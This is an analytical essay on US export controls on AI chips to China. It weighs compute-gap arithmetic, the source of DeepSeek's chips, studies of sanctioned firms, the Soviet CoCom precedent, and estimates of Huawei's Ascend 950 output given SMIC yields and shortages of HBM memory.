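Del Sozzo and colleagues then compared the B300 with the best chip that Nvidia could sell to China under each set of rules. The B300 would have been 3.54 times as powerful under the 2022 rule, and it was 23.6 times as powerful under the rules in force in 2025. When Trump approved the H200, the gap fell back to 3.54 times. The two figures match because the H800, which the 2022 rule allowed, and the H200 both have essentially the same arithmetic performance as an H100.

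The larger number overstates the B300's advantage for most large training runs. It is based on the chip's speed with 4-bit numbers, at which the B300 is exceptionally good, while those runs have mostly used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the gaps are about 15-fold and 2.3-fold. The chips also differ less in computing power per dollar. A dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as one spent on H20s, and 2.57 times as much as one spent on H200s. Del Sozzo and colleagues also assume that the controls work and that no company beyond the reach of the controls sells a comparable chip. They see little evidence in economic history that a gap of this kind lasts long.

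Their figures show how quickly a government can give the advantage away. The H200 decision cut the gap by a factor of 6.7, equal to nearly four years of progress at the measured rate. The cut was at first only on paper, since Feith notes that China had still received no H200s by April 2026.

A threshold limits only the chips that China imports. If Chinese factories make chips above it, the gap depends on how fast those chips improve and how many the factories produce. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans. The best American chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and under those plans it would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. McGuire, a former official who worked on AI policy, also expects Huawei's share of total output to shrink.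 Product plans can change, but a company has little reason to publish one that makes it look worse than it is.

The gap can widen even while China improves, because everything depends on the two rates of growth. By the rough formula given earlier, China's lag equals the time American training compute takes to double, multiplied by the number of doublings that separate the two sides. It follows that:

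growth of the lag, in years per year = 1 − (American doubling time ÷ Chinese doubling time)

If American compute doubles every six months and Chinese compute every nine, China's lag grows by four months each year, even though its compute more than doubles in that time. If both double every six months, the lag stays constant, however large the difference in chips. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington closes the loopholes, and cites an estimate that America would then have about eleven times China's compute. If compute doubles every six months, an elevenfold advantage equals a lead of about 21 months, so the two figures are at least consistent.

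Some supporters of controls prefer a limit that moves. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* sets out the plan that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, sent to the Commerce Department in August 2025. The plan would let American companies sell China chips slightly better than those China can make at scale, as long as China's total AI compute stayed below 10% of America's. By the same formula, a steady ratio of ten to one gives a steady lag of about twenty months. A fixed threshold would make the lag grow, but it would also give chip companies a stronger argument every year for selling China their older chips.

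### How DeepSeek got its early chips

DeepSeek's R1 model persuaded many commentators that the controls had failed. Allen answered them in early 2025 in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, largely by working out when the company had obtained its chips. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had about 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, months before the first controls.

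Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally because US officials made a mistake. Government sources told Allen that the officials behind the 2022 rule expected it to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They thought Nvidia would need years to design anything better for China. They did not realise that Nvidia can alter a finished chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it, which it normally does to work around manufacturing defects. Nvidia used the fuses to slow the A100's connections and sold the result as the A800. The H800 took only slightly more work. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not correct the rule until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the intervening year, some of it for chips with little use in AI. Chinese companies had almost no reason to smuggle chips while they could buy ones this good legally.

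DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, in 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which 10,000 of those chips could complete in twelve days. The company could therefore have trained V3 entirely on legal chips, and its published methods suggest that it did, because they suit a machine with slow connections between chips. CSIS calls DeepSeek's success the "lagging impact" of a flawed rule, since the chips stayed in use after officials had corrected the rule.

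Amodei adds that V3's training cost was in line with the existing trend. He rated the model level with American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year and V3 was worse than the best American models by a factor of about two, it would be expected to cost one-eighth as much to train as a year-old American model. His rating rests partly on Anthropic's internal tests, which outsiders cannot check.

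His other point, that DeepSeek had not been much shorter of computing power than the major American companies, is weaker. Relying on an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, he credited DeepSeek with 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, within a factor of two or three of what those companies had. But by that estimate 30,000 of the chips were the much weaker H20s, so the whole stock was equivalent to only about 24,500 H100s. Liang's own figure in the leaked transcript was lower still, and a smaller stock of chips can explain less of DeepSeek's results.

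### Whether China would have built its own chips anyway

The sixth premise matters because controls that speed up Chinese chipmaking would eventually defeat their own purpose. Allen replies that open trade did not keep China dependent in two industries that Washington left alone. The United States never restricted the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the machines. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers in Shanghai that now supply its Chinese competitors.

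Allen concedes that American pressure, starting with the 2018 measures against the telecoms company ZTE, strengthened China's determination to replace imports. From 2019, before any significant control applied to it, the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working full-time to remove American technology from its production. But controls can still prevent China from replacing imports, and Allen has a good example. Huawei released a "7 nanometre" AI chip, made by TSMC, in mid-2019, a year before Nvidia had one. In 2020 Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei had to turn to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. SMIC had ordered an EUV lithography machine in 2018, never received it, and has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. Allen thinks that without the chip controls, China might well have been first to build a cluster of a million AI chips.

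He also argues that if America offered China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and go on building its own. The analogy is convincing about China's intentions but less so about the technology, since taking an H200 apart does not enable anyone to make one without the right machines.

Bresnick finds the same intention in current policy. Beijing has told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools domestically, but it has also considered letting laboratories use H200s for advanced research. Bresnick compares this to an investor's portfolio, with American chips meeting present needs and Chinese chips meeting future ones. On that reading, selling China more chips helps its AI companies now and does nothing to slow its chip factories. Allen is more guarded, testifying that the controls have "both helped and hindered"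 Chinese firms, at different times and in different ways.

### Miller's doubt, and the premise that carries most weight

In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the chip historian Chris Miller found that America had a "commanding" lead in hardware. China had become a marginal producer of AI chips, and he could find only one announced plan to install Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. But the controls had "not seriously slowed" the improvement of Chinese models, which scored about as well as American ones on standard tests. He said a chip shortage might be making it harder to serve those models to many users, but he was unsure because press reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle.

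Miller thought the effect of the lead depended on how fast China could expand chip production, whether it could keep smuggling chips on a large scale, and whether progress would continue to come from ever larger training runs. He did not predict that the lead would vanish. He also asked whether the most capable models would bring the largest economic gains. If specialised products bring them instead, China could do well with much less compute.

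His finding about models remains the hardest to reconcile with the argument. In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind and expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next clusters. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the compute gap appeared to be widening, but put the American lead in models at "at least several months". It says this is because Chinese laboratories smuggle chips, rent them abroad and train on the outputs of American models. That may be right, but it weakens the most obvious test of the theory, because a supporter can always blame a loophole when the lag fails to grow.

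Several Chinese researchers expect the American lead in AI to grow, and they have no reason to flatter American policy. In House testimony published in January by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the witness quoted speakers at a Beijing conference held days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, because of the compute gap. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the American lead "might even be widening". These researchers run short of chips every day, so their forecasts are better evidence of the shortage than of its eventual effect.

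The case depends mostly on the claim that China cannot get enough compute by any route. For that claim to hold, the total compute available to Chinese laboratories, whether from domestically made, smuggled or rented chips, has to grow more slowly than that of American laboratories. McGuire's comparison covers only domestically made chips. If the Chinese total doubled as fast as the American one for two or three years, the claim would be false, even if every Huawei chip remained far worse than Nvidia's.

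The controls could slow the growth of China's compute without widening the gap between Chinese and American models, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips makes that easier to test. Suppose the rule and tighter policing slow China's compute to doubling every nine months while America's still doubles every six. China's lag should then grow by about eight months in two years, enough to show up in comparisons of models. If Chinese compute slows that much and the lag is still only several months at the end of 2028, supporters of the controls will no longer be able to blame smuggled or rented chips. They would have to show that copying American models' outputs had made up the whole difference, or accept that compute matters less than Amodei thought.

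## The case that the controls wear out or strengthen China's own industry

Critics of the controls mostly agree that China is short of chips today. They expect the shortage to end, and many think the controls are helping to end it, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from its Chinese rivals instead.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known of these critics. As the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, summarises his argument, China can make up for weaker chips by combining more of them and drawing on its other advantages, while the United States deprives its own leading companies of markets and profits. But no company would gain more than Nvidia from repeal, since Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips* puts its share of the Chinese AI chip market at 95% before the bans and zero now. Huang's claims about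 how fast his Chinese rivals are catching up therefore need support from people who don't sell chips.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, took a similar position in spring 2025. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* accepts that China's military should not get advanced American AI technology, but calls cutting off the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". It also supports keeping the controls on chipmaking equipment, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

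When reporters asked how Huawei had come up with a new chip design called LogicFolding, its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, replied that the company would not have done it without American pressure, and that he was grateful to the United States for enabling China's chip industry to grow. Xu has good reason to present a painful sanction as a triumph. The pressure on Huawei also began three years before the chip controls, in 2019, when Washington put the company on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

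*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smuggling grows with demand, developers get more out of each chip, and much of the benefit of AI goes to whoever puts it to use fastest. It proposes adding controls on access to models and cloud services.

These two criticisms partly conflict. If chips are becoming less important, as Chatham House thinks, it matters less that Huawei is learning to make them. The warning about Huawei is serious only if chips will still matter in the 2030s, and in that case keeping them from China now also has some value.

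### How a ban could build up a rival

Most Chinese AI companies would buy from Nvidia if they could. Its chips are better, and its software platform, CUDA, is the usual way to program AI chips. Engineers who move to Huawei's chips have to rewrite or adapt much of their code. A Chinese chipmaker that competes with Nvidia in an open market therefore has a weaker product and few customers to help improve it.

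An export ban takes the better chips off the Chinese market. Buyers who would have ignored Chinese chips now pay for them, and their money funds the next design. These buyers also report faults, and each program they convert to run on Chinese chips makes it easier to choose them again. The American seller loses revenue that would have paid for its own research.

Liang Wenfeng made the same point to investors in 2026, according to the leaked transcript of their meeting, saying that domestic substitution would be hard if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips normally. He is a better witness on this than Huang or Xu because he is a buyer. But DeepSeek had hardly begun to make the switch itself and was still getting nearly all its new chips from Nvidia.

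Even if all this is right, it doesn't follow that the controls increase China's computing power. They do so only if:

extra chips that China makes because of the controls > imports that it loses because of them

Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would import chips equal to 2 million H100s each year and buy another 500,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese makers. If the controls stopped all the imports, Chinese makers would need to produce five times as much before the country was back where it started. The controls could triple Huawei's sales and still leave China with 40% less new computing power each year. (The numbers are invented.)

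So for quite a few years, the controls can strengthen China's chip industry while weakening its AI laboratories. The critics' case is mainly about the years after that, when Washington would face an industry that it can't cut off and that can sell to other countries.

### What China had decided before 2022

China began funding its own chip industry long before the controls. ITIF lists three national investment funds: 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It also quotes Chris Miller's estimate that, virtually every year since 2014, Chinese governments at all levels have probably invested the equivalent of America's CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The first two funds came before the chip controls, so the controls can't have caused them. The controls may have enlarged the third fund, which was 69% bigger than the second, but the second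 was already 47% bigger than the first.

Huawei's research budget was also growing before the sanctions. It rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022, according to *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025). That is growth of about 19% a year before the 2019 listing and 12% a year after it. Huawei kept spending while its sales suffered, but the figures don't show that American pressure made its research budget grow faster.

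ITIF counts Huawei's Ascend chips as evidence that the controls accelerated China's own chip industry. TSMC made the first of them in 2019, and by 2022 Huawei was producing its successor, the 910B, in mainland China. But ITIF itself describes the 910B as only a slight improvement, and Nvidia released both the A100 and the H100 in those three years. The episode shows that Huawei survived the loss of its manufacturer, but that the loss delayed it considerably.

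The controls changed demand. Subsidies had paid for factories and designs, but few Chinese companies had given up Nvidia, which still had nearly the whole market. Chipmaking machinery shows a similar pattern. Chinese toolmakers had less than 15% of their home market before the American controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to CSIS figures that the Internet Governance Project cites. Their share is now about 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip.

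ITIF wants to keep the controls on chipmaking machines, but if a ban on chips builds up Chinese chipmakers, a ban on machines should build up Chinese toolmakers. ITIF answers that China will need much longer to copy the machines. That's convincing for EUV lithography, but much less so for simpler tools.

Beijing also caused part of the change in demand. It has ordered companies to buy Chinese chips and told customs officers to stop H200s at the border, so Washington is no longer solely responsible for Nvidia's share being zero. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have made an existing push for self-sufficiency more unified and more urgent. The evidence supports this view better than Xu's account that the push came from America.

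### What happened to Chinese firms that lost American supplies

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that controls can stimulate Chinese research. It studies a 2007 American rule that restricted goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had planned to cover 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. The researchers followed Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods and compared them with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

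The rule did work as a barrier. The affected firms' purchases of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value, and purchases elsewhere did not make up the difference. But those firms then increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3% relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers' applications for patents related to the restricted goods rose by 361%, while the suppliers' other patenting did not increase significantly.

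The two groups of goods were not quite alike, because officials chose which ones to drop partly based on whether China could get them elsewhere. The study also ends in 2013, long before the chip controls. It counts patents, which record ideas, but producing a competitive AI chip also requires a factory that can make it by the million.

Studies of the Entity List are less encouraging for China. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched Chinese companies on the list with similar ones that were not on it. Listing reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies with large patent portfolios suffered less.

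Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in research spending among listed companies between 2015 and 2022. They suggest that several earlier studies found an increase because those studies divided research spending by a company's total assets. The listed companies' assets had shrunk, so the ratio could rise even if research spending did not. The companies under the strictest licensing policy did receive more government subsidies.

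Listing also makes companies much smaller. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used financial records from 2012 to 2024 and estimated that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the typical listed firm shrank but stayed in business. The three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

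These results conflict less than they seem to, because a control affects a company that loses a supplier differently from a company that takes that supplier's place. Liu and colleagues found the largest rise in relevant patents among Chinese suppliers. Cao and colleagues, despite their negative result for listed firms, found a modest increase in patenting in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields. Under the chip controls, DeepSeek and Alibaba have lost supplies, and Chinese chip designers have gained customers. Huawei has experienced both effects, since losing access to TSMC's factories made its chips worse, but it then gained buyers who could no longer get better ones.

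Software may be adjusting as well. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied public language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. One would expect both changes if the controls pushed developers towards technology that nobody can take away. But ChatGPT and a worldwide rush into language models came in the same years, and this kind of comparison can't fully separate their effects from those of the controls.

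### What lost sales cost American companies

ITIF's warning about American research depends on a simple calculation:

research lost = sales lost × share of revenue that companies spend on research

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) considers an extreme case in which American chip companies lose all their sales to China. Those sales came to about $77 billion in 2024, and the companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research. At that rate, losing the sales would reduce research spending by about $14 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the industry's research budget.

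That case includes memory, car chips and much else that the chip controls don't cover. If American companies lost only a tenth of their Chinese sales, which is ITIF's mildest scenario, their research spending would fall by about $1 billion in the first year. ITIF also assumes that the companies can't sell the chips to anyone else, which is doubtful for AI chips. These have been so scarce that Washington made protecting American customers' supply a condition of the H200 sales. Losing China costs Nvidia little as long as it can sell every chip it can get made, but it would cost more if demand elsewhere weakened.

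The model also gives little support to the fear that controls strengthen Chinese rivals. It divides the lost sales among other countries according to their existing market shares, so South Korean companies gain 21 billion dollars in the first year and Chinese ones 9 billion. After five years, Chinese firms have 7.5% of the world chip market instead of 6.3%. The model probably understates what Chinese firms would gain in AI chips, since no South Korean company sells a substitute for Nvidia's processors, but this objection doesn't yield a better estimate.

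In the New York Fed paper *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured actual losses. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese companies to its lists and identified those companies' American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industries that sold to China, but not to listed customers.

| Effect on the American suppliers | Estimate |
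|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days | 2.5% lower |
| Market value, all 156 suppliers together | 130 billion dollars lower |
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Employment | 6.6% lower |
| Capital spending | no significant change |

The suppliers didn't find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia also led the affected American firms to export less of other products and less to other countries.

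The Chinese companies adjusted better. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. Non-American companies that already sold to them also earned more. These findings support the critics' account of how controls work, but they don't show that American research suffered, because the paper measures capital spending, not research budgets. The financial data also end in 2022, which is too early to show much about the chip controls.

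In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher compared research spending in the two years before and after the October 2022 controls at the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares. He used the companies' calls with investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. Research spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and by 27% at the others. After the 2019 Huawei listing, it had risen by about 30% in both groups.

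Schumacher's result rules out the claim that the controls left American chip companies short of research money, at least until 2024. He does not conclude that the controls are good for research. The affected companies sold chips and machines for AI, so they also gained most from the boom that followed ChatGPT. Without the controls, they might have spent even more on research.

The sales lost to export controls may also show up late. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) describes a CSIS report on three leading makers of chipmaking equipment, whose sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Chinese factories were probably stocking up before the next round of controls, and buying early would reduce their purchases in later years. A proposal in Lawfare, a legal and security site,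 would give tax credits to companies that lose sales to export controls, which would protect their research and give them less reason to lobby against the rules.

### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

Many critics therefore want the US to sell China American chips that are a generation or two old. Chinese engineers would then keep writing for CUDA, Huawei would have fewer customers, and Washington could still threaten to cut off the supply. Moolenaar's plan to sell chips slightly better than those China can make at scale is a strict version of this policy, and the H200 decision is a looser one. The US government takes 25% of the H200 revenue, which weakens the argument that these sales fund research.

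Whether the policy holds back Chinese chipmakers depends on what limits their sales:

sales of Chinese AI chips = the smaller of (what Chinese factories can make) and (what buyers want or have to buy)

If Chinese factories can make more chips than buyers want, an imported Nvidia chip takes a sale from Huawei, and the policy works as intended. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, the import only adds to China's computing power. In the spring of 2026, Chinese buyers were paying 80% more than the American price for Nvidia's B300 servers. With a shortage that severe, most additional American chips would probably have gone to companies that wanted more chips of any kind.

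Beijing can also raise demand for Chinese chips by ordering companies to buy them. Such an order guarantees Huawei a market whatever Nvidia offers, so American chip sales can hold back Chinese chipmakers only as far as Beijing allows.

Free trade kept Chinese companies on Nvidia's chips for years, which is the best evidence for that policy, but it did not stop China from building its own industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the fairly open sales before 2018 earned American firms revenue and also helped China develop some competitive capabilities. Chinese buyers have since learned that Washington can withdraw a chip at short notice, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. A company that expects to lose its supplier will prepare a replacement while it goes on buying. Washington therefore can't threaten a cut-off very often, because each threat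 gives Chinese companies another reason to leave their American suppliers.

Two supporters of controls reject the dependence policy in an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, concedes that a technologically independent China would pose a greater risk of strategic surprise. But he thinks China's history and industrial policy make it unrealistic to expect the country to stay dependent indefinitely. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security expects China to eventually build its own AI chip industry, and thinks the real choice is whether to equip Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

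Selling H200s to China has the best chance of working as a policy in software. Chinese companies that can get the chips will probably keep their most demanding work on CUDA, so Huawei will get less help from their engineers. Kumar (2025), a professor of computer engineering, argues in the opinion piece *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that America may never regain its market share even if it drops the controls. If he is right, selling early does more to keep China on CUDA than selling late, and much of the opportunity may have gone by late 2026. The drawback of selling is easier to see than the benefit, because a Chinese laboratory can start training with an H200 on the day it arrives.

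### The Soviet precedent

CoCom, the Cold War committee that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, operated from about 1950 until 1994, and its restrictions covered transistors by the mid-1950s. If denying technology to a large and determined country reliably produces a strong domestic industry, the Soviet Union should have had one by the 1980s.

The Soviet government decided in the 1960s to copy Western chips and computers, including IBM's System/360. A 1985 CIA study, described in Miller's *Chip War*, found that Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola processors appeared regularly, about five years after the originals. Soviet spies could obtain the chips, and sometimes the machines that made them, but by the time a factory had learned to produce a copy, the American companies were making newer chips.

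Miller attributes the Soviet lag only partly to the controls. Soviet chipmakers worked mainly for the military and had few civilian customers, and the country lacked specialised suppliers of materials and machinery. The policy of copying also kept them behind. The controls made each of these problems worse, but they were in force for the whole period, so nobody can say how far behind Soviet computing would have been without them.

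China has advantages that the Soviet Union lacked. Its chipmakers sell to some of the world's largest internet companies, which have money to spend and which complain when a product fails. Its engineers have also spent decades working with the suppliers and customers of the global chip industry. The United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc jointly through CoCom, whereas today's allies have sometimes followed Washington only after a delay. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, whose sales to Chinese firms rose for several years under American restrictions before the Dutch government limited them.

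Chatham House adds that computing power in the Cold War depended almost entirely on hardware, while developers can now gain much from better methods. That is true, but Soviet programmers could also improve their methods, and American laboratories can do the same now.

At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, McGuire's fivefold gap between the best American AI chip and Huawei's in late 2025 corresponds to a lag of a little over three years. The seventeenfold gap he projects for the second half of 2027 corresponds to nearly six years. China's best AI chip would then be about as far behind in quality as Soviet microprocessors were, but Chinese chipmakers would have far more customers willing to pay for their next chip than Soviet ones had.

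## How fast China can make its own AI chips

China's computing power depends on how many AI chips its factories can make and how good each one is. Huawei designs most of them. Epoch AI, a research group that studied Huawei's production plans in 2026, estimates that the company accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power made in China. Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, relies on Chinese factories much more than its predecessor did, so the steps in making it show where the equipment controls have an effect.

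### Printing circuits without EUV

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and builds up circuits on it in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. The "7 nanometre" process at SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has more than 60 lithography layers, according to *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023).

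The finest layers of a chip are the hardest for SMIC to make because it has no EUV machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its older deep-ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can't print the most closely spaced lines in one exposure. Engineers therefore split the pattern across several exposures, which have to line up to within a few nanometres. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, on the same model of ASML machine, so a ban on EUV could never have stopped China from reaching 7 nanometres. Patel and colleagues estimated that going one generation further without EUV would raise the cost of processing a wafer by about 20%, before counting the extra defects.

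The equipment controls also cover many etching and deposition machines if they are for an advanced factory, but much of this machinery works equally well for older chips. In 2023, Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of ordering machines supposedly for 28-nanometre production and using them for 7-nanometre production.

SMIC's manufacturing has since improved slightly. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, and found SMIC's newer N+3 process, as it reports in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026). Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. It expects TSMC's process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030.

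China's own lithography machines are much further behind than its chips. Its leading maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, announced a deep-ultraviolet machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, but according to the market commentator Heffernan in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, no factory has ever used it. News reports in December 2025 described a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine in Shenzhen that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines in production until after 2030. SMIC therefore still depends on imported machines, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

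### Why Huawei made its processors smaller

A factory cuts each finished wafer into separate pieces of silicon, or dies, and some of them don't work. The share that do is the yield. If defects fall at random, a larger die is more likely to contain one:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

In Epoch AI's example, a process with a 70% yield for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of only 12% for an 800-square-millimetre AI die. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. Each wafer would provide about 14 working 910C dies or 50 working 950 dies.

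Huawei could use the larger dies earlier because TSMC had made many of them, which Huawei got through a front company despite the American ban. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had a stock of more than 2.9 million dies and expected it to run out within nine months, according to The Decoder.

The move to Chinese factories made the chips weaker by one measure. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, and a 950 to only about 0.5. The 950 contains much less silicon, although it has other advantages, such as handling 4-bit and 8-bit numbers directly.

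SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside estimates vary widely. In September 2026, the Center for a New American Security estimated SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at 26%, against 90% for TSMC, according to Heffernan. TechInsights thinks yields on SMIC's N+3 process will be too low to make large AI chips viable. In 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard of a defect rate that would give a 57% yield for a die the size of the Ascend 950's. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, whereas TSMC needs about three for a similar process.

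### Memory and packaging

The processor dies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of thin memory dies connected by copper-filled holes. The US tightened its controls on HBM sales to China in December 2024, and Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the months before the change took effect. Epoch AI expects them to use up those stacks during 2026.

China's main hope of replacing foreign AI memory is CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary computer memory. In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that the company would begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of AI memory, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E units worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's units performed more like the previous generation.

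Modest improvements to each layer would raise those yields a lot, because every layer in a stack has to work. If a stack has eight layers and each is equally likely to fail, a total yield of 25% means that 84% of the layers succeed, and 70% means 96%. CXMT could nearly triple its output by raising each layer's success rate by about 12 percentage points. But it lacks some of the best machines for the job. American rules restrict the equipment that fills the copper connections, although much of the equipment for aligning and bonding the layers is freely available.

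CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly into HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that it earned a gross margin of nearly 85% on its main business in the first half of the year. CXMT would give up some of that profit on each wafer it switched to HBM, and most of the HBM would be defective. As of November, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to the same article.

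Huawei's workaround for the shortage is to sell two versions of the 950. The 950DT has HBM and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR probably uses cheaper memory, similar to that in phones, with a bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data fetched from memory. The 950DT is for writing answers and training models.

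In packaging, a factory mounts two processor dies and their memory on a common base. China has large packaging companies, and the controls leave them access to most of the machines they need, but they still lose many chips. About 75% of 910Cs survived this step in early 2025, according to CSIS's industry sources, cited in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Each failure wastes good processors and scarce memory.

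### From wafers to H100-equivalents

With these figures, it's possible to estimate how many Ascend 950s China could make in a year if it had unlimited memory. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and thought that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them for its AI chips. At 20,000:

1. SMIC processes 240,000 wafers for Huawei in a year.
2. Each wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, so there are 34 million dies.
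3. At a yield of 26%, 8.9 million of them work.
4. Each chip needs two, which makes 4.5 million pairs.
5. If 75% survive packaging, Huawei gets 3.3 million chips.
6. At half an H100 each, they equal about 1.7 million H100s.

Memory reduces this a great deal, because:

finished chips = the smaller of (working processor pairs) and (sets of memory), less packaging losses

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 units of the 950DT's 96-gigabyte version. That is 7% of the 3.3 million chips for which SMIC could make processors. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output shows that Huawei makes up part of the difference with other memory. The last column applies the rates of 0.5 and 0.8.

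| Memory | Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Only about a seventh of that computing power comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Even that estimate may be too high if Tom's Hardware is right that nobody in China makes HBM in volume.

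Memory would still be the limit if SMIC's yield were well below 26%. Yield would have to fall to about 8% before SMIC could no longer supply the processors for all the 950s in the table. The conclusion is more sensitive to how many wafers Huawei gets. JP Morgan, in figures relayed by 3DTested, expected Huawei to get the equivalent of only 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2026. By area, that is enough for about 720,000 of the smaller 950s before packaging losses. On that estimate, a shortage of processors would limit the 950PR, while HBM would still limit the 950DT.

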